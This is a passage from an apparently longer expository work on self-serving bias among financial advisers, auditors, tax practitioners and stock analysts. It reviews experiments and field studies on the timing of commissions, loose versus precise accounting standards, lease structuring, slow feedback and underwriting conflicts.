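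The simplest explanation is that these advisers knew their advice was bad and gave it for the money. They didn't need to deceive themselves, so the order of information didn't affect them. On this reading, the experiment contains both kinds of bias that are hard to separate in audits. About three in ten advisers would knowingly give bad advice for the dollar. A similar number would give it only if they could first persuade themselves that it was sound, and the remaining four in ten or so gave honest advice throughout.

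Carelessness may explain some of the 30 percent, but probably not all of it. People who choose at random pick the worse option only half the time, so 60 percent of the advisers would have had to be guessing. The division into three groups is also only approximate. If 30 percent of advisers always took the money, at least that many should have recommended the paid option when the alternative was merely never worse, but only 25 percent of the late learners did. Chance differences between groups could explain this, or a few advisers may have found it easier to overrule themselves in some cases than in others.

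If most of the 30 percent knowingly gave bad advice, removing ambiguity is only a partial remedy. It stopped the advisers who needed an excuse, but stopping the others would have required a penalty or someone to check the advice, which is at least possible when there is a clear answer.

### Beliefs and the advisers' own money

The effect of timing suggests that advisers change their minds, but they might instead be preparing a justification they don't believe. In online replications, Gneezy and colleagues therefore measured what advisers believed about the investments and which they would choose for themselves. On both measures, advisers leaned further towards the investment that carried a commission if they learned about the commission before evaluating the options rather than after.

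The advisers' choices for themselves are the more persuasive evidence, because someone who is only pretending to like an investment has no reason to choose it when a bad choice would leave them worse off. An adviser might make that choice to stay consistent with the recommendation, but that would also be a sign of how much people want to believe their own advice. The result resembles the slanted private valuations in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment.

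### Which model fits the steps

The belief-shift model predicts that bias should have fallen most when advisers lost their best excuse. When choosing an investment involves a trade-off, advisers can honestly be very uncertain about which one suits the client. Almost no uncertainty remains when the alternative is never worse, so the gap between early and late learners should have shrunk sharply. Instead, it stayed at about 28 points and fell to zero only when advisers had no excuse left. This is close to what the justification model predicts for a choice between two options, where a weak excuse works as well as a strong one until it becomes unacceptable.

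Ridout's model does not fit this result perfectly. Good and reasonable people don't prefer an investment that can never do better than the alternative. If the model requires every respectable ranking to put the better investment first, the bias should have disappeared one step earlier. The advisers must have accepted a weaker excuse than a strict reading of the model allows, perhaps that the client might lose nothing by taking their advice.

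Having an excuse also doesn't explain why timing matters. Advisers could cite risk or return just as easily after evaluating the investments as before. Ridout argues that people try to keep successive decisions consistent, so an adviser who has privately ranked the investments can no longer adopt a different ranking. The changes in belief also fit Engelmann and colleagues' second model, in which people really change their beliefs, but only up to a certain point.

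With only three pairs of investments, a curve that fell steeply at the end would look much like a threshold, and there is no scale for checking whether the steps between pairs are equal in size. The main comparison also used a single commission of $1, so it can't test whether a bigger payoff produces more bias, the other prediction that separates the models.

Still, if auditors behaved like these advisers and a regulator settled which contract counts for *most* renegotiated debts, the auditors would carry on much as before with the remaining exceptions.

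### Advisers who want to see the commission first

If learning about a commission late keeps advice honest, advisers who care about honesty might ask to learn about it late. In a 2023 paper, Silvia Saccardo and Marta Serra-Garcia let advisers choose whether to see their incentive first or assess the product first. Advisers received both pieces of information before making a recommendation, so those whose judgment the commission didn't affect would have had little reason to care about the order.

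In experiments with more than 9,000 participants, most cared about the order. About 30 percent preferred the order that made it harder to distort their beliefs, and over 40 percent preferred the one that made it easier, even when their preference cost them money.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia randomly decided whether advisers got the order they had asked for. This let them test whether the order itself had an effect, since the people who asked to see the product first may just have been more honest than the rest. Advisers who wanted to limit their bias by seeing the product first were less biased only when they got that order. Likewise, those who preferred to see the incentive first gave more self-serving advice only when they saw it first.

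This complicates the view that people deceive themselves without noticing. Some of the advisers seem to have had some idea how seeing the commission first would affect them, and chose to see it first. But there are more innocent reasons to ask about pay first. Advisers may be curious, or they may already intend to take the commission and want to avoid the trouble of studying the product. Paying to see the commission first makes idle curiosity a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that the adviser wanted to be fooled.

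A voluntary version of the safeguard would therefore miss many of the people it was meant for. A firm that wanted the benefit would have to impose the order on everyone, which is harder in auditing because an auditor knows who is paying before opening the first file. A colleague who doesn't know which answer the client wants could still decide which contract counts, and the firm could give the auditor that definition along with the file.

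## Loose and precise accounting standards

If the rulebook had specified which contract counts, the auditor could not have chosen the convenient one and called the renegotiated debt "performing". Accounting is a good field for finding out whether tighter wording works in practice, because its standard-setters have written both loose and precise rules for decades, and researchers have tested both kinds on working auditors, tax advisers and finance chiefs. The results conflict, with some professionals favouring their own side more under loose wording and others under precise wording.

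### "The major part" and 75 percent

A loose standard states its test in words such as "probable", "material" (large enough to matter to someone reading the accounts) or "the major part", while a bright-line rule sets a numerical cut-off.

Suppose a company leased a crane for 15 years, promising rent with a present value of £8 million. Under a 1976 American standard, this was a capital lease if it covered 75 percent or more of the crane's useful life, and the company recorded both the crane and the £8 million debt on its balance sheet. A shorter lease that met none of the standard's other criteria was an operating lease, and the company disclosed the future rent only in the notes. Companies tend to prefer operating leases because these make them appear to owe less.

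Under a rule with a 75 percent threshold, a company that leases a crane for 15 years of its expected 20-year life has to report the debt on its balance sheet. If the lease is one month shorter, it covers 74.6 percent of the crane's life, and the debt appears only in the notes. The international standard of the time instead based the decision on whether the lease covered "the major part" of the asset's life. One month could hardly matter under that wording, but two accountants could disagree about whether 60 percent was enough.

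Another American standard requires a company to deduct an uncertain loss once it is "probable" and the company can reasonably estimate it. Suppose everyone agrees that the customer who owes £2 million has a 60 percent chance of never paying. The company deducts the loss if "probable" means more likely than not, but deducts nothing if it means at least 75 percent. *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* (Nelson, 2002) reviews studies in which audit managers read such words very differently from one another. They also read "probable" differently from one context to the next, in ways the standard-setters had not intended.

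Numbers do not always produce more agreement. Of three studies in the review on auditors' risk ratings, one found more agreement when auditors used numbers, and two found more when they used phrases. A chance of default has to be estimated, unlike the length of a lease, which anyone can count in months.

### How auditors read vague wording

Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996), in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, asked experienced auditors whether they would let a client use an aggressive reporting method, meaning one slanted towards the result that management wants. The decision depended on the meaning of "reasonable estimate" in the standard on uncertain losses. The experiment varied the risk that the client would expose the auditor to lawsuits and damage the auditor's reputation. Auditors with an incentive to allow the aggressive method justified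 it through their reading of the standard, while those with a riskier client read the same words more conservatively.

Auditors interpreted the same wording differently according to their interests, which is good evidence that a vague standard lets those interests affect judgment. Those interests could lead an auditor to either understate or overstate a loss. An auditor who overstates a loss for fear of a lawsuit has also departed from the judgment of someone with no stake, even though the accounts look cautious.

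In a 1994 experiment, Trompeter asked audit partners to consider three cases. The rules plainly prohibited the client's preferred accounting treatment in one case, while in the other two it was wrong but arguable. Partners were more likely to allow it in the arguable cases, but the cases also involved different kinds of transaction, so clarity was not the only difference. Salterio and Koonce varied the precedents instead. Auditors generally followed precedents that all pointed one way, but when the precedents were mixed, they tended to allow the client the more aggressive treatment.

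Auditors also get less support against management when the rules are vague. In a 1987 experiment by Knapp, audit committee members (the directors who oversee a company's audit) were less willing to back the auditor when the dispute was about materiality than when it was about a disclosure the rules required. Ng and Tan found that auditors were more likely to accept a client's aggressive accounting when there was no authoritative guidance and the audit committee was weak.

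### From the wording to the evidence

In 1995, Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson ran two experiments to test whether replacing a vague verbal threshold with a stricter numerical one would make tax practitioners' decisions less aggressive. Under the verbal threshold, practitioners used the vague wording to support aggressive decisions. Under the numerical threshold, as Nelson describes, they interpreted the evidence more liberally and made equally aggressive decisions.

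Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser may claim a doubtful deduction without drawing attention to it if the courts have a "reasonable" chance of upholding it. The adviser puts the chance at 30 percent and calls that reasonable. The authorities then replace "reasonable" with "at least 40 percent." This leaves room for judgment only in estimating the chance, so the adviser rereads the old court cases, finds one more of them relevant, and decides that the chance is 40 percent after all.

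The same thing can happen with the crane. If engineers could honestly expect it to last anywhere from 18 to 22 years, a 15-year lease covers between 68 and 83 percent of its life. The company only has to estimate 20.5 years instead of 20 to bring that share down to 73 percent and take the debt off its balance sheet. A reviewer would find the arithmetic correct and would have to challenge the estimate of the crane's life instead.

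Tax work probably makes this easier than most auditing does, because tax advisers openly argue for their clients and court decisions can support many readings. The adviser in the example also had to move only 10 points from an honest estimate of 30 percent. Under the belief-shift model, a 90 percent threshold would have been much harder to reach, so displacement should be weakest when the honest estimate is far from the threshold.

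Even the process of justifying a decision may give auditors some latitude. Kennedy and colleagues found that auditors considered their reporting choices easier to justify after consulting another partner. This held regardless of how aggressive the choice was or how closely they had followed the partner's advice.

### Safe harbours

The company could also keep its estimate of the crane's life and ask the owner for a lease of 14 years and 11 months. Accountants call it structuring when a company changes the transaction itself to get the accounting treatment it wants. A bright line then acts as a safe harbour, protecting a company that stays on the permitted side from challenge even if the deal defeats the purpose of the rule.

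Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, surveyed 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms. The auditors described 515 cases where they believed a client was trying to steer its reported profit, a practice called earnings management. The table shows the share of these attempts that the auditors made the client correct.

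| | Client relied on a judgment or estimate | Client structured the transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Loose standard | 39% of 292 | 33% of 21 |
| Precise standard | 62% of 156 | 15% of 46 |

Precise standards helped auditors when the client had not planned for the rule, and many of these clients seemed not to know it. Another survey, of 93 audit partners, found that unambiguous standards strengthen the auditor's position in negotiations. Under loose standards, auditors often allowed an attempt because they could not prove the client wrong, but they allowed others because the change lowered that year's profit and seemed cautious and harmless.

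Once a client had structured a deal to fit a precise rule, auditors rarely objected. They were usually reluctant to argue that the deal's substance should outweigh its form, even when the rule came with a warning that its criteria did not apply in every case.

Taken at face value, these figures imply that precise standards would lose their advantage if about 49 percent of attempts were structured. Auditors corrected 39 percent of all attempts under loose standards. Under precise standards, they would correct 62 percent if no client structured its deals, and about half a point less for each additional percentage point of attempts that were structured. In the survey, 23 percent were structured, so auditors corrected 51 percent of attempts under precise standards, more than under loose ones.

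That comparison favors precise rules, because auditors may not recognize a well-structured deal as an attempt to manage earnings, and the survey would then miss it. On the other hand, the survey could not count attempts that clients abandoned because a clear rule prohibited them. Standards were not randomly assigned to transactions either. Unlike bad debts, leases have fixed terms that suit a numerical rule and are also easy to rewrite.

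Company accounts offer mixed evidence on how common structuring is. Imhoff and Thomas found that after the 1976 standard, companies that had relied heavily on capital leases reported far fewer of them and more operating leases. Kallen (2026), in *Hidden Leverage in Nonfinancial Corporations*, counts operating leases before 2019 among the main forms of corporate debt kept off the balance sheet. But Caskey and Ozel's study of 142 airlines and 7,712 public companies from 1990 to 2012, as described in UCLA Anderson Review, found "no evidence" that accounting strategy plays a major role in leasing decisions. These findings can all be true, because an airline may lease its jets for ordinary business reasons and still shorten the contract to 74 percent of their useful life. Accounting rules could therefore affect the terms of leases without much affecting how many there are.

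### Preparers under loose standards

Auditors see only what the company has already decided to propose. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) studied that earlier decision in experiments where chief financial officers classified a lease they had a short-term reason to keep off the balance sheet. The officers were significantly less likely to report aggressively under a loose standard than under a precise one, the opposite of what one would expect if vague wording simply made biased reporting easier.

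Other experiments found effects in the same direction. Psaros and Trotman asked people whether a company had to combine its accounts with those of another business. When incentives favoured leaving the other business out, marginally more people did so under a precise rule than under a loose one. Peytcheva showed people a picture that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, and paid them in a way that favoured "rabbit". The kind of standard made no difference when the picture was fairly clear, but when it was more ambiguous, fewer people gave the profitable answer under the loose standard than under the precise one.

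Agoglia and colleagues argue that a loose standard leaves the preparer exposed. A finance chief who stays under 75 percent can point to the number, but one who decides that 74 percent is not "the major part" may have to defend that reading to a regulator who disagrees. Their data suggested that preparers were cautious because they worried about regulators second-guessing them and cared about the real economic substance of the lease.

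In *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, Hunter, Rose and colleagues partly repeated the experiment with 135 experienced preparers in the United States and Bangladesh. Each played the financial controller of a company just short of the profit that analysts had forecast. Classifying a lease as an operating lease would close the gap. The lease ran for seven years with an option to renew for an eighth, which counted toward the lease term only if the renewal price was a bargain. Even the preparers with the 75 percent rule therefore had to judge whether the price was a bargain before they could apply the rule.

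The experiment also varied when the company's managers could sell the shares they received as pay. Some preparers read that managers could sell at any time, and others read that managers had to hold their shares for at least five years. Preparers rated their decision from 1 (definitely an operating lease) to 10 (definitely a capital lease), so a higher average means less aggressive reporting.

| Managers' shares | "The major part" | 75 percent or more |
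|---|---|---|
| Can be sold at any time | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| Locked for at least five years | 5.1 | 6.4 |

The preparers were more cautious under the loose wording with short-term pay, as in the 2011 study, but less cautious under it with long-term pay. Hunter and colleagues argue that preparers who expect their bosses to care about the company's future worry more about a lasting debt on the balance sheet and less about what regulators will think of this year's profit, and that a loose standard lets them act on that worry.

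The reversal is statistically significant (p = 0.026), but the gap in each row is less certain. If any rating of 6 or more counts as a capital lease, the regression results imply that with short-term pay, 66 percent of preparers chose one under the loose wording and 46 percent under the cut-off (p = 0.095). With long-term pay, the figures were about 38 and 58 percent, and a similar calculation gives a p-value of roughly 0.11. So the study is better evidence that incentives change the effect of precision than that either kind of standard is safer under a particular kind of pay.

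Preparers under the loose wording also took "the major part" to mean 63 percent on average. This made the loose test stricter for many of them, which could have led them to record the debt even if they did not fear regulators. Controlling for this did not change the results. When Hunter and colleagues kept only the 26 of 67 preparers under the loose wording who read it as 70 to 80 percent, the pattern looked similar but was not statistically significant.

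### Exposure to later challenge

Hunter and colleagues found no sign that worry about regulators explained the preparers' choices, which leaves that part of the 2011 account in doubt. Concern for economic substance did help explain those choices. Preparers may have been asking what the lease really was, a question that a loose standard prompts more than a percentage threshold does.

Other research makes it plausible that uncertainty about how others will judge a decision can make people cautious. Nelson and Kinney found that auditors reported more conservatively when the relevant probabilities were ambiguous than when the experimenters stated them precisely. In *The Impact of Rule Precision, Information Ambiguity, and Conflicting Incentives*, Brink, Gooden and Kohli Mishra (2014) gave people a financial incentive to report aggressively and varied how ambiguous the information was. They found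 less self-interested reporting at high ambiguity than at moderate ambiguity, which they attribute to people's general dislike of ambiguity. The shift formula does not predict this fall, because it has bias growing steadily with uncertainty.

This caution depends on someone being likely to object. Nelson therefore recommends standards loose enough to offer no safe harbour, and enforcement strong enough to make aggressive reporting unattractive. Interests would still influence how people read the standard, and the regulator would rely on fear of a penalty to outweigh the wish to please the client. The accounts may become less flattering without becoming more accurate, since a preparer who fears a penalty can overstate a loss. Most of these experiments measured how aggressive a decision was, so they cannot show how far it was from what a neutral accountant would have decided.

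Field studies generally favour looser standards. *Principles versus rules based standards* (2024) reports a significant improvement in accounting quality after American companies adopted a revenue standard with fewer detailed rules. *The Relationship between Principles-based Accounting Rules and Audit Fees* (Wan, Drum and Liu, 2022) found that auditors charge less when a company's standards rely more on principles. The saving was larger at companies with strong governance, and also after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American oversight of auditing. This fits the idea that loose standards work best under supervision, although a low fee can also mean the auditor did less work.

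### Guiding the auditor's reasoning

Another approach is to keep the standard but change how auditors think about it. Backof, Bamber and Carpenter (2016), in *Do auditor judgment frameworks help in constraining aggressive reporting?*, ran an experiment with managers and partners at the four largest audit firms. They required some participants to weigh the pros and cons of alternative accounting methods, as an advisory committee to the SEC had recommended. This made those participants less tolerant of aggressive reporting under a less precise standard. It gave them a reason to consider the treatment the client had not proposed.

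Weighing alternatives helps less when the client can point to a number. Backof and colleagues therefore combined it with asking auditors to think about the issue in increasingly abstract terms. An auditor might first ask whether the crane lease passes the 75 percent threshold, then what the company is getting for its money. The combination made auditors less tolerant of aggressive reporting under both precise and imprecise standards by shifting their attention from the client to the substance of the deal.

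Later research gives reason to be careful with such methods. In the dissertation *How Does “Fit” Versus “Non-fit” Affect Audits of Estimates?*, Hong (2019) expected auditors to judge better when their mindset (concrete or abstract) suited their focus (avoiding failures or achieving gains), but they judged worse. Abstract thinking may not help every auditor with every task.

Checklists can make auditors' bias worse. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* describes an experiment in which experienced auditors from a large firm judged aggressive reporting more leniently if they had used a checklist of required disclosures. The effect was stronger for auditors hired by the company's management than for those hired by an independent audit committee. A completed checklist can reassure an auditor in the same way as a lease of 74 percent, since every item is in order and the auditor has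 less reason to ask whether the accounts mislead.

A proposed safe harbour for auditors, the "audit judgment rule", would stop inspectors and courts from second-guessing a judgment that an auditor had reached rigorously and in good faith. *Does an Audit Judgment Rule Increase or Decrease Auditors' Use of Innovative Audit Procedures?* found in an experiment that the rule made auditors less likely to choose innovative procedures, especially when audit risk was high, even though they believed those procedures were more effective. To be protected, they would have had to show that their reasoning was rigorous, and traditional methods were easier to defend.

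### When precision helps

Precise rules reduce bias when they depend on facts that are hard to dispute and that the person with the stake cannot easily change. A stricter threshold made no difference to the tax practitioners' decisions because they could dispute the evidence. Companies could change their leases, so auditors corrected only 15 percent of the attempts that clients had structured around precise rules. Auditors had their best results in the survey when the rules were precise and clients had not structured their attempts around them.

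The benefit of a clear rule also depends on whether anyone enforces the loose standard it replaces. Replacing a standard that nobody enforces gives up very little. But if the loose standard makes preparers cautious because they expect a challenge, a cut-off may remove that caution by showing them exactly how far they can go.

According to Chicago Booth's *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting*, a formal model by Gao, Sapra and Xue supports using rules when evidence about a company's accounts is weak, to prevent manipulation by management, and principles when the evidence is sufficient. Peytcheva's duck and rabbit experiment suggests the opposite, since the precise standard did worse when the picture was unclear. A rule can probably help with weak evidence only if it doesn't rely on that evidence. For instance, a rule to deduct every debt more than six months overdue requires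 no judgment about whether the customer will pay. But customers would sometimes later pay these debts in full, and a client could try to avoid the deduction by extending the due date.

Standard-setters eventually reduced what companies could gain from how a lease was classified. Under revised American and international standards issued in 2016, companies put the assets and debts from nearly all leases on the balance sheet, whether a lease covers 74 percent of the asset's life or 76. Shortening the crane lease by a month no longer keeps £8 million of debt off the balance sheet. To keep it off, a company would have to argue that its contract for the crane is not a lease.

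## Slow feedback and forecasts nobody will soon test

A company that raises its estimate of a crane's life from 20 years to 20.5 will wait two decades to find out whether it was right. By then the 15-year lease will have ended, and the finance chief and auditor who accepted the estimate will probably have left those jobs.

Prompt feedback could have limited their bias in three ways. People who expect the truth to come out soon may resist believing what suits them. People who turn out to be wrong may correct themselves. And people who see the results of hundreds of judgments may become better judges, which reduces the uncertainty that allows bias. Any of these effects can fail without the others failing. For example, an auditor may fear being proved wrong soon but learn nothing when it happens.

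### Expecting to learn the answer

Drobner (2020), in *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, tested whether merely expecting to learn the truth restrains what people believe. In Munich, 200 people solved 15 puzzles like those in an IQ test and joined random groups of four. They estimated their chances of having come first, second, third and last, and could win €2 under rules that rewarded honest estimates. Half then learned that they would be told their true rank at the end of the session, and half that they would not. Next, everyone heard whether they had beaten one randomly chosen member of their group, and estimated their chances again.

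Bayes' rule determines how far each person should have moved. The table shows how many extra places people moved for each extra place the rule required, so an unbiased group would score 1.

| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| True rank stays hidden | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| True rank revealed at the end | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Everyone reacted too little to news about their rank. But people who would never learn their actual rank treated good and bad news very differently (p = 0.004), while those who were about to learn it treated them alike. After bad news, the first group lowered their estimate of their rank by about a third of a place, whether the news called for a small change or a large one. They also rated the test as more important for study and work if the news had been good, which the other group did not do.

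The difference between the two groups is less certain than the difference within the first group. Drobner's estimates imply a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference between groups. He also randomly assigned whole sessions of 20 people to the two conditions, and with only ten sessions, the groups were more likely to differ by chance than if he had assigned people individually. In both groups, the average final belief was close to what Bayes' rule required.

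Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, reproduced all of these results from the original data but found that 87 of the 200 people had given some chance to an impossible rank. A person cannot have come first after losing to a member of their group, or last after beating one. Without these 87 people, the gap between good and bad news in the hidden-rank group halved and was no longer statistically significant, though only 59 people remained in that group.

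Dropping these people may also have removed some of the bias. When the rank was going to stay hidden, 25 of the 50 people with bad news made the mistake, compared with 16 of the 50 with good news. When the rank was going to be revealed, the figure was 23 for both groups. Some of the 25 may have been confused and others unwilling to give up on first place, but the numbers are too small to tell.

Drobner compared people who would learn the truth within the hour with people who would never learn it, but most professionals find out eventually. In *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution* (Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy, 2025), participants received imprecise signals about how well they had done on an IQ-related task, and learned their true rank four weeks later. They gave unfavourable signals less weight than favourable ones. If a month's delay is enough to bring the bias back,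 the prospect of learning in December what happened to a customer's debt probably does little to keep an auditor who signs in March from being biased.

In an older study, *Abandoning Unrealistic Optimism* (1996), the psychologist James Shepperd and colleagues asked the same students to predict their exam scores at several points. A month before the exam the predictions were too high. After the exam they fell, and just before the students received their grades they were too low. The students were more likely bracing themselves for disappointment than responding to new information. People usually know more about an outcome as it gets closer, which could explain why predictions become more accurate, but it doesn't easily explain why students who had already handed in their papers became too pessimistic.

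Drobner cites a 1998 study in which people became more pessimistic about whether they had a serious medical condition if they would soon get a test result, and a review reporting that voters become less hopeful about their candidate as election day approaches. People who expect an answer soon are therefore less optimistic, but not necessarily more accurate. An auditor who expected to learn within days whether the customer would pay might set the estimate too low.

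None of these people earned anything for reaching the comfortable answer. An auditor is paid by the client, who may renew the contract in April, eight months before anyone learns whether the customer paid. Even an auditor who expects to be proved wrong therefore has a reason to please the client.

### Bad news that fades

Even when feedback arrives, its effect may not last if it is unwelcome. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, gave people feedback on their performance in an intelligence test and compared their beliefs soon afterwards with their beliefs a month later. Good news had a lasting effect on beliefs, but the effect of bad news faded, and people were worse at recalling it.

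Incentives for accurate beliefs weakened this pattern, which suggests that people could still recall at least some of the bad news if they had a reason to try. Rewards for accuracy may work better for memories than for the striped patterns that Engelmann and colleagues flashed on a screen, because people can go back to a memory.

Repeated feedback doesn't necessarily correct overconfidence. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers who competed repeatedly in a tournament with large rewards and learned each time how they had done relative to the others. The managers still predicted their future results too optimistically and remembered their past results as better than they were, and those who made one error tended to make the other. They had prompt, clear feedback about something that affected their pay, so slow feedback cannot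 be the only reason overconfidence persists.

Rosy memories can affect what people do as well as what they say. *Motivated Procrastination* (2024) reports a four-week experiment in which people had to finish a tedious task of unknown length. Those with more room for motivated reasoning became more optimistic about how much work was left and put more of it off. The researchers traced this optimism to memory.

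People may forget selectively without any wish to protect themselves. The economist Conlon describes how the memories people rehearse can produce beliefs that merely look motivated. A manager who tells friends about a good quarter will remember it better for having told the story, even if the manager told it to entertain them. Incentives could still improve recall in that case, so Zimmermann's result is consistent with both explanations.

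A written record helps when feedback is slow or when nobody will soon test a forecast. An audit firm could put last year's estimates for late-paying customers beside the sums those customers paid, and the partner would have to look at both before estimating this year's. The partner would still want to believe the same thing, but could no longer keep believing it by forgetting how past estimates turned out.

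### Learning to judge

Even a person with no stake and a perfect memory needs something to learn from. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied firefighters' quick and often excellent decisions, tried to settle when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Their article *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen next, and the expert must have had long enough to learn those cues from quick, clear feedback.

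Chess players get both useful cues and feedback. A stock picker may get daily feedback on prices, but public information does little to predict which share will do best, so stock pickers learn less from years of practice than it seems. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since people can feel sure of their judgments even in fields where nobody has any skill.

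People can learn the wrong lesson even from quick feedback. In one story, an early twentieth-century physician was proud of his ability to identify patients who were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and did not wash his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true because he was infecting the people he examined.

An auditor may be skilled at some parts of the job and not others. One who estimates hundreds of small household debts a year, and sees most of them paid or written off within months, has a good chance of learning to recognize a bad debt. The same auditor may value a thirty-year pension promise only twice in a career, and so have little chance to learn from the results.

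Lack of skill alone isn't bias, because an untrained auditor with no stake should overestimate some debts and underestimate others. But poor training widens the range of figures the auditor can honestly consider, which means a fee can shift the estimate further in one direction. It also makes that shift harder to notice, because large errors aren't unusual.

### A twofold underestimate of a rare event

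Some forecasts go untested even when the outcomes are immediate and nobody forgets them. Suppose an engineer tells a dam's owner that the dam has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, but the true chance is 2 percent. The owner prefers the lower figure because it makes insurance cheaper. Assume each year is independent and the owner repairs the dam after any failure.

If the risk of failure is 2 percent a year, the engineer has about a 45 percent chance (0.98^40) of working for 40 years without seeing one. A failure would not prove the engineer wrong either, because a dam with a true risk of 1 percent a year has about a one in three chance of failing at least once in the same period.

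A reviewer would need a much longer record to expose the error. Over 900 years, there would be nine failures on average if the engineer's 1 percent were correct, and 18 at the true rate of 2 percent. A reviewer who objected to 15 or more failures would wrongly accuse an engineer whose 1 percent was correct about 4 percent of the time, and would catch the twofold underestimate about 79 percent of the time. With a shorter record, the reviewer would have to accept more false accusations or miss more errors.

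The wait is shorter if the engineer assesses many dams. Ninety similar dams would supply 900 dam-years of experience in ten years, but this helps only if the dams fail independently. If one storm breaks a dozen dams in the same valley, the failures mostly reflect that storm, and the reviewer learns little about the engineer's other estimates. The same difficulty arises for any rare harm, including a serious accident involving an AI model.

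For most of a career, then, an engineer could defend either 1 percent or 2 percent from the record. The engineer can settle on the figure the owner prefers without overlooking any failure.

### Stock analysts and their employers' clients

Stock analysts are a useful field case because each one publishes several opinions about the same company, and some can be checked sooner than others. An analyst at an investment bank typically forecasts the company's earnings for the next quarter or year, estimates earnings growth over about the next five years, and recommends that investors buy, hold or sell the shares. The bank may also earn fees from the company for underwriting, or arranging the sale of new shares to investors. When it does, researchers call the bank's analyst "affiliated" with that company.

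Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting Relationships, Analysts' Earnings Forecasts and Investment Recommendations*, compared affiliated analysts with unaffiliated ones.

| Published opinion | When events test it | Affiliated analysts compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term earnings forecast | When the company next reports, within months or a year | Not generally higher |
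| Long-term growth forecast | After several years | Higher |
| Recommendation | No agreed date | More favourable |

Slow feedback would produce this pattern. If a company earns $1.00 a share and the analyst forecast $1.30, everyone can see the error on the day of the announcement. An error in a growth forecast takes much longer to show. Suppose the analyst predicts growth of 15 percent a year and the company manages 8. After one year its earnings are about 6 percent below the forecast, which a single poor quarter could explain. After five years they are 27 percent below, but few investors will still have the original report.

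Investors seem to have allowed for some of the bias. Lin and McNichols found that share prices fell more when a lead underwriter's analyst said "hold" than when an unaffiliated analyst did, as though investors suspected that the affiliated analyst meant "sell". Investors reacted similarly to "buy" and "strong buy" from either source.

When two groups of analysts disagree, we can tell which was wrong only by comparing their forecasts with later results. Patricia Dechow, Amy Hutton and Richard Sloan (2000) did this for growth forecasts made around share offerings, in *The Relation between Analysts' Forecasts of Long-Term Earnings Growth and Stock Price Performance Following Equity Offerings*. The forecasts were too high in general, and analysts at the banks leading the offerings made the highest ones. These analysts' forecasts were also higher when the company paid the bank larger fees. The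 shares that did worst afterwards tended to be those for which these analysts had predicted the fastest growth.

Those results make an honest difference of opinion a less likely explanation. But unaffiliated analysts were also too optimistic, perhaps because they hoped to win the company's next offering for their own banks or because they shared the general excitement about a growing company. Comparing affiliated analysts with them could therefore understate the effect of a financial interest.

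Besides the speed of feedback, the three opinions differ in how certain the evidence is and how clear the standard is. Evidence about growth in five years' time is less certain than evidence about next quarter, and uncertain evidence allows more wishful reading even if the answer comes quickly. "Buy" is a vague standard because it may mean that the shares will rise or that they will rise more than the market, often over no stated period. The study shows more slant where several kinds of latitude occur together, but it cannot measure how much of the slant comes from delay.

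For a public test to discourage biased forecasts, the result also has to matter to the forecaster. Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik found in *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003) that analysts with more accurate earnings forecasts were more likely to move to better jobs, but that among equally accurate analysts, optimistic ones had an advantage. When analysts covered companies that their own firms had underwritten, accuracy mattered less to their careers and optimism mattered more. Earnings announcements exposed these analysts' errors just as quickly, but their employers gave the errors less weight.

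### Banks that choose companies their analysts like

Affiliated analysts could be more optimistic even if fees don't distort their judgment, because the optimism may come before the fee. A bank may seek business from companies its analyst already admires, and a company may prefer a bank whose analyst admires it.

If that were the only explanation, affiliated analysts should usually have made higher near-term earnings forecasts too, since a person who admires a company tends to expect good results next year. Lin and McNichols did not generally find higher forecasts. The argument isn't conclusive, because an analyst might honestly expect a poor year followed by rapid growth.

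Poor results for the recommended shares don't rule out selection either. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), Roni Michaely and Kent Womack found that newly listed companies did worse after a "buy" from their own underwriter's analyst than after one from an analyst elsewhere. But suppose five honest analysts make ordinary errors in valuing a company, and the company hires the bank whose analyst gave the highest value. That analyst has probably overestimated the company, so the shares will tend to disappoint even though the fee influenced nobody. A comparison within each bank is more telling. Most of the banks in the study did better with recommendations on companies that other banks had taken public, which suggests that their analysts could judge a company well when it was not a client.

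Evidence on how companies choose banks gives less support to the idea that they simply select those that already rate them highly. In *Competing for Securities Underwriting Mandates*, Alexander Ljungqvist, Felicia Marston and William Wilhelm (2006) examined more than 16,000 American share and bond offerings. After allowing for existing relationships and other influences, they found no evidence that an aggressive recommendation improved a bank's chance of winning the business. The finding also leaves unclear what banks gained from their optimism, although a bank may wrongly believe that a favourable rating helps it win business, or may want to keep a client it already has.

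Researchers can also look at what analysts do after the relationship begins. O'Brien, McNichols and Lin (2005), in *Analyst Impartiality and Investment Banking Relationships*, found that affiliated analysts were slower than others to downgrade a company from "buy" or "hold", and quicker to upgrade it from "hold". Initial admiration could explain a high starting rating, but it explains these later differences less well. Even so, an analyst who really admires a company might take longer to accept bad news about it.

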